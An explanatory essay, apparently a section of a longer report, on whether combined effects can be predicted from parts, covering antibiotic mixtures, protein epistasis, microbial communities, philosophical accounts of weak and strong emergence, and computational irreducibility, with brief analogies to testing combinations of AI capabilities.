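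The model predicted that four particular drugs would reinforce one another, relative to independence, more than any other mixture. They did so more than any other mixture tested, halving the total dose needed to cut growth by half. Three of the four belong to one family and probably act on the same target. Under a different standard baseline, which adds up doses instead of multiplying effects, the four drugs don't interact at all. Whether the mixture is synergistic therefore depends partly on the definition, but the prediction of its effect was correct under any definition.

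The two studies are compatible, because they used different strains, doses and mostly different drugs, and above all different rules for what to expect. Katzir and colleagues point out that an emergent interaction always depends on the baseline. Tekin and colleagues had already argued, about earlier formulas of this kind, that a better way of mixing pair effects may help explain three-way interactions but does not eliminate them. For predicting the outcome alone, Katzir and colleagues have the stronger case, because they fixed their rule before they tested the large mixtures. But someone using the simpler formula could not have told from the pairs that it was the wrong one.

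Knowing the mechanism may further reduce the number of tests. *Minimal biophysical model of combined antibiotic action* derives the interactions between pairs of antibiotics from how the drugs enter a cell and block its ribosomes, which make proteins. With such a model, someone could in principle calculate the effects of pairs from those of single drugs, then use the pairs to predict trios.

### Proteins: simple rules that are hard to find

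A protein is a chain of amino acids, and replacing several of them at once often has an effect that one would not expect from replacing each alone. Geneticists call this epistasis. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, reanalysed 20 experiments that measured how well different variants of a protein worked. The number of possible variants ranged from 32 to 160,000 per experiment.

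Their model gives each variant a score $s$, which is a sum of effects for single amino acids and for pairs. One curve then turns the score into the measured result:

$$y = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

$L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest results the experiment can register. The curve arises because a protein that already does not work cannot get worse, and a fully working one has little room to improve.

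A model with only single effects and the curve had a median $R^2$ of 0.91 on variants held back from the fitting. Adding pairs raised this to 0.96, with a minimum of 0.92, and adding trios made little further difference. Without the curve, the median for single effects alone was only 0.59. In one set of antibody variants, 99.9% showed no measurable binding, and most of the apparent complexity came from the limits of the scale. Including the curve raised the share of variation that single effects explained in this set from 1% to 97%.

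Park and colleagues estimated each effect as an average over variants of every kind, including those with many changes at once, so this result does not show that small combinations can predict large ones. When they instead started from one natural protein, fitted the effects to variants with up to three changes, and predicted the variants with more, the median $R^2$ was below 0.2. A tester who starts with a bare AI system and adds up to three capabilities at a time is in much the same position.

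Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), who produced some of the original data, object to parts of this analysis in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. They point out that few researchers use the fragile method that did so badly. Most fit their models by regression over the whole data set, which gives the same predictions as the method of Park and colleagues when each site has two possible amino acids and the fit has no penalty for complexity. On this view, the disagreement is about how to describe the results. In their example, the variant with both of two changes scores 1 and the other three variants score 0, the same pattern as the key and the box. If effects are measured from the variant with neither change, each change has no effect alone and everything is interaction. If effects are measured as averages over all four variants, each change has an effect of 1/2, because variants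 with it score 1/2 on average and variants without it score 0.

In the averaged description of this example, single effects account for two-thirds of the variation among the four scores, although neither change does anything alone. With three required parts instead of two, single and pair effects account for 86% of the variation among the eight possible combinations. Yet somebody who had tested every combination except the full trio would have seen seven zeros and had no reason to predict anything but an eighth. A model with only single and pair effects can therefore have a high $R^2$ even when no test of a pair could have revealed the effect of the full trio.

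Dupic and colleagues also see no good reason to apply the curve to many of the 20 experiments, because the measured quantity was already a free energy, the scale on which biochemists would expect effects to add. Park and colleagues answer that instruments have limits too, whatever they measure. Dupic and colleagues found that, without such a curve, a model with interactions among up to five changes made the best predictions on one of the antibody data sets.

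Even when the rule is simple, it can take a lot of data to find. Park and colleagues asked how many randomly chosen variants they would have needed for an $R^2$ of 0.9. The median was 5% of all variants, excluding the three smallest experiments. But the number differed greatly between two antibody experiments, each with 65,536 possible variants. One needed 99 variants, because nearly all of them gave an informative reading. The other needed more than 16,000 to identify ten effects, because almost every variant was at the bottom of the scale. A test on which nearly every AI system scores zero would have the same problem.

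Results from other work on molecules are mixed. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* finds that single and pair effects explain almost all the variation in a protein that switches genes on. *Inference and Visualization of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* examines a short stretch of genetic code that affects how efficiently bacteria make a protein. At three neighbouring positions, interactions among three sites explained more of the variation than pairs did (8.4% against 4.8% on average), and single effects explained only 2.6%. Screening sites by their separate effects would have underrated these positions, which act mainly through combinations. A large 2024 study of protein stability did not capture interactions among three or more mutations, according to the Wellcome Sanger Institute.

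Even pairs can be too numerous to test easily. *How far can you go?*, a review that favours approximating three-way effects by pairs, counts about 18 million possible pairs of amino acids in a protein of 300. A fitted model may also predict a combination's effect well without explaining much about why it occurs, because a pair term need not correspond to two parts touching. *Epistasis* warns that this physical interpretation is hard to justify for distant parts of a molecule, and harder still for three or more mutations.

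### Microbes that depend on each other

Communities of microbes are a harder test, because the parts are alive and change one another's surroundings. A simple rule for predicting from pairs would be that a species survives in a larger group if it can coexist with each of the other survivors when only those two are present. The rule would fail if a third species changed how one species affects another, for example by breaking down a poison that one of them makes.

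The effect of a combination can sometimes be predicted from how the parts of a system depend on each other. *Weakest-Link Dynamics Predict Apparent Antibiotic Interactions in a Model Cross-Feeding Community* studies two species of bacteria that feed each other, so that neither can grow much faster than the other. If drug A halves only the first species' growth and drug B halves only the second's, the community grows at half speed with either drug or with both, because it grows only as fast as its slower species. The drugs therefore interact in the community, even though they don't interact in either species on its own.

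The researchers found that drugs sometimes interacted differently when the species lived together. Only three of the drug combinations they tried had non-additive effects, but the weakest-link rule correctly predicted all three from how each species responded alone. The prediction also required knowing that each species feeds the other, which testing either species alone would not have shown.

### When pairs are not enough

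The successful predictions were made under similar conditions. Moderate doses of antibiotics slow bacterial growth to varying degrees, so each pair gives an informative measurement. The dose model also has a plausible general form, and the drugs presumably affect one another in similar ways whether three or ten are combined. Under these conditions, a few interaction numbers can predict much of a larger combination's effect.

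Measurements of pairs fail to predict a combination's effect if a result requires three things together and any two of them produce none of it. In Spera's model, one rule with three inputs is enough to cause this failure, and two of the eight rules for booking a trip have three inputs. Pair measurements also fail if the combination changes the conditions under which they were made. Park and colleagues caution that the experiments they analysed left most of each protein unchanged, which presumably preserved its overall shape. A mutation that altered the shape could change many of the pair effects at once. It is an open question whether adding a capability to an AI system is more like adding another antibiotic or changing a protein's shape.

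A rule that predicts well on average may still have rare exceptions, and measures of average accuracy can easily miss them. Suppose a tester predicts the success rates of all 1,024 combinations of ten capabilities with an $R^2$ of 0.96, and the true rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Now suppose one combination has a predicted success rate of 10% but a true rate of 90%. Its squared error of 6,400 adds 6.25 to the average squared error. The total variance is 400, so the $R^2$ falls only from 0.96 to about 0.94. Most people would still call that an excellent model, and a random check of 50 combinations would have only about a 5% chance of including the exception.

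The biological data do not rule out such cases. Park and colleagues looked for variants whose results differed from the pair model's prediction by more than a fifth of the full range. They found none in six of the experiments and between 0.02% and 2% in the others, though some of these may be measurement errors. In a set of 160,000 variants, those rates would give 32 to 3,200 exceptions. Katzir and colleagues found no clear exception among 115 mixtures, but ten drugs allow 968 mixtures of three or more. Even if they had chosen the 115 at random and would have noticed every exception among them, about two dozen of the 968 could be exceptions without making their result surprising.

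Not every exception is harmful. In the data of Tekin and colleagues, emergent effects leaned towards antagonism, meaning the full mixture tended to do less than the smaller ones implied. But an attacker needs only one combination that works, and will search for it instead of sampling at random. A tester can use a random sample to put a limit on how common exceptions are, but to find a particular one, the tester has to try that combination or know something about the mechanism behind it. In the three-point example, no number of separate tests would reveal that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together lead to $f$, but reading the rule would.

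## What do philosophers mean by weak and strong emergence?

When biologists fail to predict the effect of a drug mixture, they naturally assume that a better rule exists and that somebody may find it. Philosophers have asked whether this is always true, or whether some wholes behave in ways that no study of their parts could reveal. The terms "weak emergence" and "strong emergence" come from this debate, but authors use them for quite different things. The reasons are easiest to see in the oldest texts.

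### Mill on forces and chemicals

In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), Mill contrasted two ways in which causes act together. In the first, anyone who knows what each cause does alone can calculate what they do together. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body travels as far north and as far east as each force would have carried it alone. This is true even when causes cancel out. A stream that fills a reservoir and a drain that empties it both have their full effect, although the water level stays the same.

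Chemicals behave differently. Water has none of the obvious properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and two liquids mixed in the right proportions may form a solid. Mill thought that in such cases some of the laws governing the separate substances stop applying and new laws, which he called heteropathic, replace them. Chemists of his time usually had to try a new combination to find out what it would do.

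Mill went on to separate whether effects add up from whether they can be predicted. He was sure that the actions of a compound would never be the sum of the actions of its elements, but he hoped that chemists would find a constant relation between the two that would let them predict a compound before making it. They already had a few such rules. For example, two dissolved salts will exchange components if one of the possible new combinations is insoluble.

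Mill was similarly hopeful about biology. He thought the laws of life might not follow from the laws of the separate ingredients, but complicated facts about living things might follow from laws that appear in fairly simple combinations. This is much the same strategy as predicting the effect of a mixture of ten antibiotics from measurements of pairs. He was not hopeful about sensation, because he thought nobody could ever predict that a tongue would taste anything, however much they knew about the gelatine and fibrin in it.

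### Broad's definition

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave the debate its standard definition. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) began with the claim that predicting any whole from its parts requires both knowledge of how each part behaves separately and a composition rule, neither of which can be derived from the other.

His example is two taps running into a tank. Together they don't necessarily deliver the sum of what each delivers alone. If they share a pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open, so the parts behave differently together. If one tap runs hot and the other cold, each may deliver the same amount as before, but the volume changes when the water mixes. Even Mill's forces do not add in the everyday sense. Velocities of 3 and 4 miles an hour at right angles give 5 miles an hour, and somebody had to discover that rule by experiment.

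People overlook the need for a composition rule because they already have one in familiar cases. Someone who has never seen a clock can work out how it will run from a description of its construction, because springs and wheels follow the same laws in other machines. Broad called such a whole mechanistic.

An emergent whole would be different. Write $R(A,B,C)$ for a whole made of parts $A$, $B$ and $C$ in the arrangement $R$. A property of this whole is emergent if:

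- every whole with the same kinds of parts in the same arrangement has the property, and
- nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of $A$, $B$ and $C$ alone or in wholes of other forms.

To explain "even in theory", Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who has no trouble with difficult calculations and can see the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If chemistry were emergent, the archangel would still have to look at a sample of silver chloride to learn its properties.

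Common salt was another of his examples. Sodium is a metal that reacts violently with water and chlorine is a poisonous gas, but their compound is edible. As far as Broad knew, no study of sodium, of chlorine, or of their other compounds would have told a chemist what salt is like. He thought chemistry was the most plausible example of emergence, but he did not claim to have proved it and left the question to chemists. He was confident of emergence only for qualities such as smell. If chemistry were mechanistic, the archangel could predict that ammonia dissolves readily in water and how it affects the nerves of the nose, but not what it smells like.

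Broad also saw two ways to describe the failure with salt. Either sodium has a latent property that appears only in the presence of chlorine, or sodium's properties never change and chemists lack a general law for combining them with chlorine's. He thought the choice mattered little. If he is right, whether a part "behaves differently" in a whole depends partly on how we describe it, and the distinction between a context-dependent part and an unknown composition rule is less sharp than it looks.

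### What quantum mechanics did to the salt example

In 1927, two years after Broad's book, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to calculate how two hydrogen atoms bond. Physicists can now use laws learned from other systems, such as the hydrogen atom, to explain why sodium gives up an electron to chlorine, and why the resulting charged atoms stack into a hard crystal that dissolves in water. These properties of salt are therefore not emergent by Broad's own definition. Chemists in 1925 could not predict them because physics was incomplete, not because of an ultimate law about sodium and chlorine.

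The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that British Emergentism, the movement to which Mill and Broad belonged, made no philosophical mistake and ended because of this kind of scientific progress. Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute this history in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. They found many philosophical attacks on emergentism from the 1920s onwards, but no text from the period that treats quantum mechanics as a serious threat to it. The physicist Niels Bohr even held that biology must take the existence of life as a starting point that cannot be explained. But Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute only why philosophers abandoned emergentism, and leave aside McLaughlin's further claim that it is false. Nothing in their evidence makes salt a good example again.

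One open question in chemistry is whether a molecule's structure can be derived from quantum mechanics alone. Broad mentions acetone and propionaldehyde, which contain the same atoms in the same numbers but in different arrangements. Scerri writes in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* that such substances have identical Hamiltonians. A Hamiltonian is the expression for a system's total energy, from which a quantum calculation starts. If both substances have the same starting point, the calculation alone can't strictly yield the structure of either, and in practice chemists usually supply the positions of the atomic nuclei.

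The philosopher Robin Hendry takes this as evidence that a molecule's structure has causal powers of its own. *The strong emergence of molecular structure* gives his test, which is whether the molecule would behave differently if only the more basic laws governing its ingredients determined what it did. *Open questions on emergence in chemistry* calls the matter "far from settled". Even if Hendry is right, the salt example would still fail, because Broad's definition assumes the archangel already knows the arrangement $R$, while Hendry is asking where that arrangement comes from.

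### Two conditions inside one definition

Boogerd, Bruggeman and colleagues (2005), in *Emergence and Its Place in Nature*, noticed that a property can meet Broad's definition for two independent reasons.

- **The vertical condition:** the property does not follow even from complete knowledge of how the parts behave inside the whole.
- **The horizontal condition:** nobody can deduce how the parts behave inside the whole from how they behave alone or in other wholes.

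The example of the child who runs wild only when both friends visit meets the horizontal condition, because the noise does not follow from how the children behave on other days. It fails the vertical condition, because what each child does on the day fully explains the noise. The smell of ammonia is the reverse case if Broad is right, because someone who knew everything that every nerve does while a person sniffs ammonia would still not know what it smells like.

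Boogerd and colleagues think everything in a cell has a mechanical explanation, so they do not look for vertical emergence there. They claim instead that cells show horizontal emergence. To defend this claim, they have to say which "other wholes" the investigator may study, and they admit that Broad was unclear about this. He sometimes allowed wholes as complex as the one in question and sometimes only simpler ones.

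Whether a property counts as emergent depends largely on which systems the investigator may study. If the investigator may study the parts only in isolation, nearly everything is emergent. Even the weight of a pile of sand would be, because studying each grain alone doesn't show that weights add. If the investigator may study larger wholes, nothing is emergent, because a full explanation of a larger whole already covers the smaller whole inside it. Wholes of equal complexity cause a similar problem, since some are almost identical to the one in question. Boogerd and colleagues therefore allow only simpler wholes. They add that an experimenter may not copy the conditions a part meets inside the full system, because that would use knowledge of what the experimenter is trying to predict.

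### Two stable halves and an unstable whole

Their main example is a short chain of reactions in a cell. Three enzymes work in a row. The first turns substance $X_0$ into $X_1$, the second turns $X_1$ into $X_2$, and the third turns $X_2$ into $X_3$. The surroundings keep $X_0$ and $X_3$ constant. If the enzymes work at rates $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, the amounts in the middle change as follows:

$$\frac{dX_1}{dt} = v_1 - v_2, \qquad \frac{dX_2}{dt} = v_2 - v_3.$$

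The chain is in a steady state when all three rates are equal. It is stable if it returns to that state after a small disturbance.

An experimenter can split the chain in two by holding one substance constant at a time, so that only $X_1$ varies in the first half and only $X_2$ varies in the second. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the amounts by which the two substances exceed their steady levels. Suppose, for illustration, that $x_1$ shrinks at a rate of 1 per minute for each unit of excess in the first half, and $x_2$ shrinks at a rate of 2 per minute for each unit in the second, so both halves are stable.

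Now let both substances vary. Each extra unit of $X_1$ gives the second enzyme more to work on, which adds 1 per minute to the production of $X_2$. Suppose also that $X_2$ speeds up the first enzyme and slows down the second, so that each extra unit of $X_2$ raises the net production of $X_1$ by 4 per minute. Near the steady state,

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + 4x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_1 - 2x_2.$$

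If the chain starts with an excess of 1 unit of $X_1$ and 0.4 units of $X_2$, then $x_1$ changes at −1 + 1.6 = 0.6 per minute, and $x_2$ at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 per minute. Both excesses grow, and the chain moves further and further from its steady state, even though each half is stable on its own.

In general, the whole becomes unstable when the effects of the halves on each other outweigh the effects that keep each half steady. Here the effects between the halves multiply to 4 × 1 = 4, and the effects within them multiply to 1 × 2 = 2. The whole can be unstable only if each half influences the other, because otherwise the first product would be zero.

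Boogerd and colleagues conclude that nobody could predict the behaviour of such a system, even in principle, from its simpler subsystems. That is true if the investigator knows only that each half is stable, because two stable halves can make a stable or an unstable whole.

But the prediction above needed only four numbers, and an investigator can get all of them from the halves. The −1 and −2 come directly from the tests described above. To find the 4, the investigator holds $X_2$ constant at one level, then at a slightly higher level, and measures how much faster $X_1$ builds up. The same procedure on the other half gives the 1.

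Boogerd and colleagues reply that the four numbers are correct only near the steady state, and that the levels of $X_1$ and $X_2$ in that state are properties of the whole system. Someone who has studied only the halves has no good reason to hold $X_2$ at one level rather than another. But an investigator can test each half at every level, draw the resulting curves, calculate where all three rates are equal, and read off the four numbers at that point, all without looking at the whole chain.

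Biochemists do something similar when they build a computer model of a cell, and Boogerd and colleagues describe the method themselves. An experimenter measures how fast each enzyme works at different concentrations, then combines the measurements in a set of equations. They write that the properties of a bacterium's enzymes, measured in isolation, are enough to determine everything the organism can do. It is hard to see how that fits with unpredictability in principle. They insist that their notion does not depend on anybody's ignorance, because they allow the investigator complete knowledge of the simpler systems, but that knowledge would include the curves showing how each enzyme's speed varies with concentration.

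The example therefore shows something narrower than they claim. As with Spera's two safe agents, correct verdicts on the parts are not enough to determine the verdict on the whole, but more detailed knowledge would be.

A better case for the horizontal condition would be a part that, like the child, changes only when several others are present together. An example would be an enzyme that changes shape only when two other proteins are both attached to it. Somebody who knew the position of every atom in all three molecules might still be able to calculate the change, so what can be predicted "in principle" depends on how finely the investigator may describe the parts as well as on which wholes they may study.

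Broad had made a more modest version of the point in 1919, one that did not depend on what an archangel could deduce. In a passage that Boogerd and colleagues quote, he argued that chemists know how a compound behaves in the surroundings where they have tried it. The inside of a living body may be far outside that range, so it would not be surprising if the compound did something new there.

### Strong emergence

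Most philosophers who write about strong emergence have something like the vertical condition in mind. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it are not deducible, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He calls it weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected, given the principles of the lower level. One of his examples of weak emergence is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. Someone who had read only the rule would probably not expect gliders, but they follow from the rule and the starting pattern. Neural networks are another of his examples. He thinks their behaviour can be deduced from the simple units inside them, though this may be very difficult.

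Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He gives two reasons. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could not, it seems, deduce what it is like to see red. There also seems to be no contradiction in a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. He thinks copying a person's brain state would copy their experience too, but only because additional laws connect the two. He also thinks a sufficiently powerful mind could deduce the facts of chemistry, biology and economics from all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness.

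Chalmers also separates emergent qualities from emergent behaviour, which matters for arguments about what a system will do. Consciousness, which is a quality, could be strongly emergent even if every particle in the brain moved exactly as physics predicts. Strongly emergent behaviour would mean that particles in certain complex arrangements move differently than the laws for simpler arrangements predict. Philosophers call this downward causation, because the whole affects its parts. Chalmers sees nothing incoherent in it but knows of no established example. He thinks quantum measurement is the most likely place to find one, because on some interpretations a quantum system changes in a special way when measured.

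Other philosophers include downward causation in the definition of strong emergence. For Timothy O'Connor, a strongly emergent property influences the parts in a way that the parts' own powers do not account for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes a version he developed with Hong Yu Wong, in which the parts cause the emergent property over time, rather than fixing it at each moment as the positions of bricks fix the shape of a wall.

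Mark Bedau finds strong emergence uncomfortably close to magic. He accepts that it is logically possible, but asks where an emergent power could come from if not from the powers of the parts. He also doubts that scientists have any use for the idea. An emergentist can reply that basic laws never come from anything deeper. Nobody derives the strength of gravity from something more basic, and physicists accept it because the evidence is overwhelming. That seems a fair answer to the charge of magic, but a new basic law would need the same sort of evidence, and nobody has produced it outside the disputed case of consciousness. The early emergentist Samuel Alexander said that people should accept emergent qualities with "natural piety", and Hilbert and Sartenaer report that many of his contemporaries found this ludicrous.

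### Kim's two objections

Jaegwon Kim, probably the most influential critic of emergence, argued that an emergent property has no effects of its own. Suppose a decision to wave makes your arm go up. If physical events in your brain and muscles are enough to raise the arm, the decision either is one of those physical events under another name or contributes nothing. The emergentist can avoid this conclusion only by denying that the physical events were enough. Hilbert and Sartenaer point out that Stephen Pepper had posed much the same dilemma in 1926.

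Defenders of strong emergence usually accept that physics alone is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines strong emergence by its conflict with the principle that every basic physical effect has a purely physical cause. The dispute is then about an empirical question, whether some complex systems break the laws that govern simpler ones. Hendry's claim about molecules is an attempt to find such a system.

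Kim's other objection is that Broad's concept may contradict itself. In *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible*, Kim (2009) first asks who is doing the deducing. If it is an ordinary person, "not deducible" may only mean that the person is bad at logic. Broad's archangel avoids that problem because it finds every proof there is. But in standard logic, whatever follows from a set of premises has a proof, so if the archangel cannot deduce a property from the facts about the parts, the property does not follow from them. Broad also says that the parts completely determine the property, which Kim takes to mean that it does follow from those facts, contradicting the claim that it cannot be deduced.

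Chalmers offers the obvious solution, which is that the parts determine the property only with the help of extra laws connecting the two levels. Broad called these trans-ordinal laws. Kim replies that this is not what Broad meant, because Broad thought the parts and the laws of their own level were enough to determine the property.

Broad's text does not clearly support Kim here. In the passage Kim relies on, Broad says that whenever silver and chlorine combine in the right way, the result has the properties of silver chloride. He then says that the law connecting those properties with silver and chlorine is, as far as anyone knows, unique and ultimate. The natural reading is that this extra law helps determine the compound's properties. If so, strong emergence is a coherent concept, and its serious difficulty is still the lack of examples.

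### Emergent relative to what?

Other philosophers thought it was a mistake to treat emergence as a fact about things themselves. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a property is emergent only relative to a theory, a way of dividing the whole into parts, and a list of facts about those parts. It is emergent if it cannot be deduced from the theory and those facts, so it may stop being emergent with a better theory or a longer list. The properties of salt, for example, were emergent relative to the chemistry that Broad knew but are not relative to quantum mechanics.

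Ernest Nagel defended a similar view in 1961. Hilbert and Sartenaer quote an earlier example of his, which is about whether properties add up as well as whether they can be deduced. Nagel wrote that the thermal properties of a solid are sums of the properties of its parts in quantum theory but not in the classical theory of moving molecules, though the solid is the same. On this view, a claim that a property is emergent needs to name a theory, just as a report of an interaction needs to name the scale.

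Boogerd and colleagues reject the relative view because they want emergence to be a feature of cells rather than of anyone's theory. But their example counts as emergent only relative to a particular list of permitted evidence, so in practice it fits the relative view fairly well.

Strong emergence can fit it too, as emergence relative to the true and complete theory of the parts, with every fact about them on the list. Nobody has such a theory, so any failure to deduce a property might be due to strong emergence or to something missing from the theory we have. In a passage that Boogerd and colleagues quote, Broad concedes that apparently emergent laws in the physical world might always be due to imperfect knowledge of microscopic structure or "our mathematical incompetence".

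The relative view is more practical for anyone testing a system, because other people can check a claim such as "this result does not follow from the single-capability tests and our present understanding of how the capabilities combine." A claim that the result is unpredictable in principle is much harder to check, and the history of salt is a good reason to be suspicious of it.

### What "weak" and "strong" mean in different hands

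The word "weak" has at least four meanings among these writers, and "strong" varies too.

| | Weak emergence | Strong emergence |
|---|---|---|
| **Boogerd and colleagues** | The whole has a property that none of its parts has, and the parts and their arrangement fix it | Nobody can deduce the property from the parts in simpler wholes |
| **Chalmers** | The property is unexpected, given the lower-level principles | Nobody can deduce the property from all the lower-level truths |
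| **Bedau** | The property follows from the parts, but only a simulation can derive it | The property has a power over the parts that does not come from them |
| **Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy** | The property is real and distinct, but physics fixes everything about it | The property brings new basic powers |

Whether the instability of the three-enzyme chain counts as emergent depends on the definition. Boogerd and colleagues classify it as strong emergence. By Chalmers's definition it is weakly emergent at most, and only if it surprises somebody. By Bedau's it is not even weakly emergent, because it can be derived with a few lines of algebra, without a simulation. The "strong form of emergence in cell biology" that Boogerd and colleagues announce therefore has a complete mechanical explanation, requires no new laws of nature, and could be reproduced by an ordinary computer model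 of the enzymes.

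## If behaviour can be found only by running the system, is it unpredictable?

Unlike the three-enzyme chain, some systems have no known algebra that shows how they will behave. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the rule governing the parts and the system's external conditions, but can be derived only by simulation. Simulating the system means applying the rule step by step and seeing whether the state appears. The only external condition in a closed system with no element of chance is the starting state, while those in an open system also include whatever enters or leaves along the way.

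### Five cells and 1,103 steps

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, the grid of cells in which gliders appear. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three are alive, and otherwise dies.

Some patterns are easy to forecast. A glider is a group of five living cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Anyone can therefore calculate that an undisturbed glider will move 250,000 cells in a million steps, without running all those steps.

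The R pentomino, another pattern of five cells, behaves very differently. It is a column of three cells, with a fourth to the left of the middle one and a fifth to the right of the top one. In the first step, the middle cell has four living neighbours and dies. The empty cells above and below the left-hand cell each have three living neighbours and come alive, so six cells are now living. The pattern then spreads irregularly, leaving debris and throwing off gliders.

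Some patterns grow for ever, such as "glider guns", which keep firing new gliders into empty space. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether the R pentomino grows for ever was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, leaving debris that fits into an area of 51 by 109 cells. Some of its gliders keep travelling, but each always has five cells, so the number of living cells stops growing.

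All of this follows from the parts, because the rule and the five starting cells determine every step. Anyone who worked through the steps by hand would get the same result. Bedau therefore accepts that weakly emergent states are predictable in principle, which he says separates his idea from Broad's. He also argues that the need to simulate is not a human weakness, since even a vastly faster calculator would have to go through the steps.

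However, he acknowledges that he has no proof of this for the R pentomino. His evidence is that nobody has found a shortcut. Broad had similar evidence about salt, so "only by simulation" is usually best read as "only by simulation, as far as anyone knows".

Once someone has run the pattern, its fate is known, because the same five cells always do the same thing. Past runs can also help with patterns that nobody has tried. Bedau considers whether a random starting grid will produce a glider within about 100 steps. In general, nobody can tell without running that grid. But a researcher can run many other grids to measure how often a glider appears, and since one usually does, forecast that the next grid will probably produce one too.

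### How much simulation, and of what?

In 2008 the philosopher Paul Hovda proposed that a state is more emergent the more simulation is needed to derive it. This seems natural if weak emergence depends on the need to simulate. On his view, a fact that takes a million steps to derive is more emergent than one that takes ten.

It is difficult to decide what counts as a step. If updating the whole grid is one step, the R pentomino takes 1,103. If updating a single cell is one step, and the simulator tracks only the final area of 51 by 109 cells, it takes over six million. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) reports in *Setting the Demons Loose* that Hovda acknowledged this problem. It is therefore hard to compare amounts of emergence between systems that scientists describe in different ways. For a practical purpose, such as deciding whether a simulation will finish in time, the relevant measure is how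 long it takes on the available computer.

Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that Bedau's definition is too broad. A patternless scatter of living and dead cells may be derivable only by simulation, but there is nothing about it to explain. Berenstain proposes also requiring that the state be compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a list of all its cells. This requirement excludes pure noise but not a grid of blinking and gliding shapes.

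The condition excludes less than it seems to. "Start with the R pentomino and apply the rule 700 times" is a very short description of a large, messy grid. Any state that a short rule produces from a simple start is compressible in this sense, however random it looks. A state could fail the condition only if the start was random or random events occurred along the way.

Berenstain cares about patterns because they can help us predict. Someone who attends to gliders instead of cells can often tell what will happen next. Not every pattern helps in this way, since an analyst can draw many curves through past share prices and most of them won't predict tomorrow's. Berenstain therefore borrows a further requirement from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, that a real pattern must extend to cases nobody has observed yet.

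### When there is no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method of finding its outcome is essentially faster than going through the process itself. Tabatabaei Ghomi explains the idea with bacteria that divide once per generation. To count the bacteria that come from a single one after 20 generations, a program that adds one for every division needs 1,048,575 additions. A program that doubles the total each generation needs 20 doublings, and one that calculates $2^{20}$ by repeated squaring needs only five multiplications. The growth of the bacteria is therefore highly reducible. If it were irreducible, no method would be much faster than following it generation by generation.

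Wolfram's examples are rows of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules, which Wolfram numbers from 0 to 255. Under some rules, the row soon becomes uniform or repeats itself. Others produce intricate or apparently random patterns, and Wolfram thinks most of these are irreducible.

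However, behaviour that looks random can still be predictable without running every step. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives rule 90 as an example of the apparently random kind. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. The colour of a cell after 1,024 steps then depends on only two cells in the first row, those 1,024 places to its left and right. It is black if exactly one of them was, so we can work out its colour without computing the 1,023 steps in between.

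Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility would not make a process unpredictable in any ordinary sense. Wolfram never defined irreducibility exactly, so Tabatabaei Ghomi goes through the possible definitions and finds that each rules out only a very demanding kind of prediction.

- **No general method exists.** Some of these systems can act as universal computers, and no single method can say of every computer program whether it will ever stop. But different methods may still work for large groups of cases.
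- **No method has a lower growth rate of computing time.** Computer scientists compare methods by how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger, which guarantees a winner only for large enough problems. In a finite race, a method with a worse growth rate may finish first, and one with the same growth rate may be twice as fast.
- **An exact answer takes impossibly long.** Finding the shortest route through 100 towns is a famous example. Fast methods often find a route that is nearly the shortest.

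Scientists usually accept predictions that are imperfect, cover only some cases and reach only a limited way ahead. Weather forecasters, for example, measure their success on a scale. One common measure, the Brier score, is based on how far a forecast's stated probabilities were from what happened, and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). Suppose it rains on ten days running, and two forecasters both favour rain on six of them and sun on the other four. The one who is always 60% confident scores 0.48, and the one who is always 90% confident scores 0.66. Neither score is very good, but it would be odd to say that only one of them predicted the weather.

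Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that Bedau faces a dilemma. If "unpredictable" means impossible to predict with perfect accuracy, then every natural system is unpredictable and the word doesn't distinguish one from another. If it means something less strict, an irreducible system may still be predictable.

This is a good argument against treating irreducibility as proof that prediction is hopeless, but it does not supply any predictions. The mechanics of pendulums and pinballs are both well understood, but only the pendulum has a formula for its position at any time. Tabatabaei Ghomi shows that a very good forecaster of pinball is possible, but this does not help anyone who has to predict the ball's path now.

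### Predicting the feature that matters

People usually don't want to know everything about a system. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about $10^{25}$ air molecules. Each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the room's temperature is easy to forecast, as is the flow of water through a pipe.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for similar simplifications in Wolfram's 256 rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single new cell, which throws information away. They then looked for a simple rule that described the new cells exactly. A rule passed if simplifying the original system and then running the rule always gave the same result as running the original system and then simplifying.

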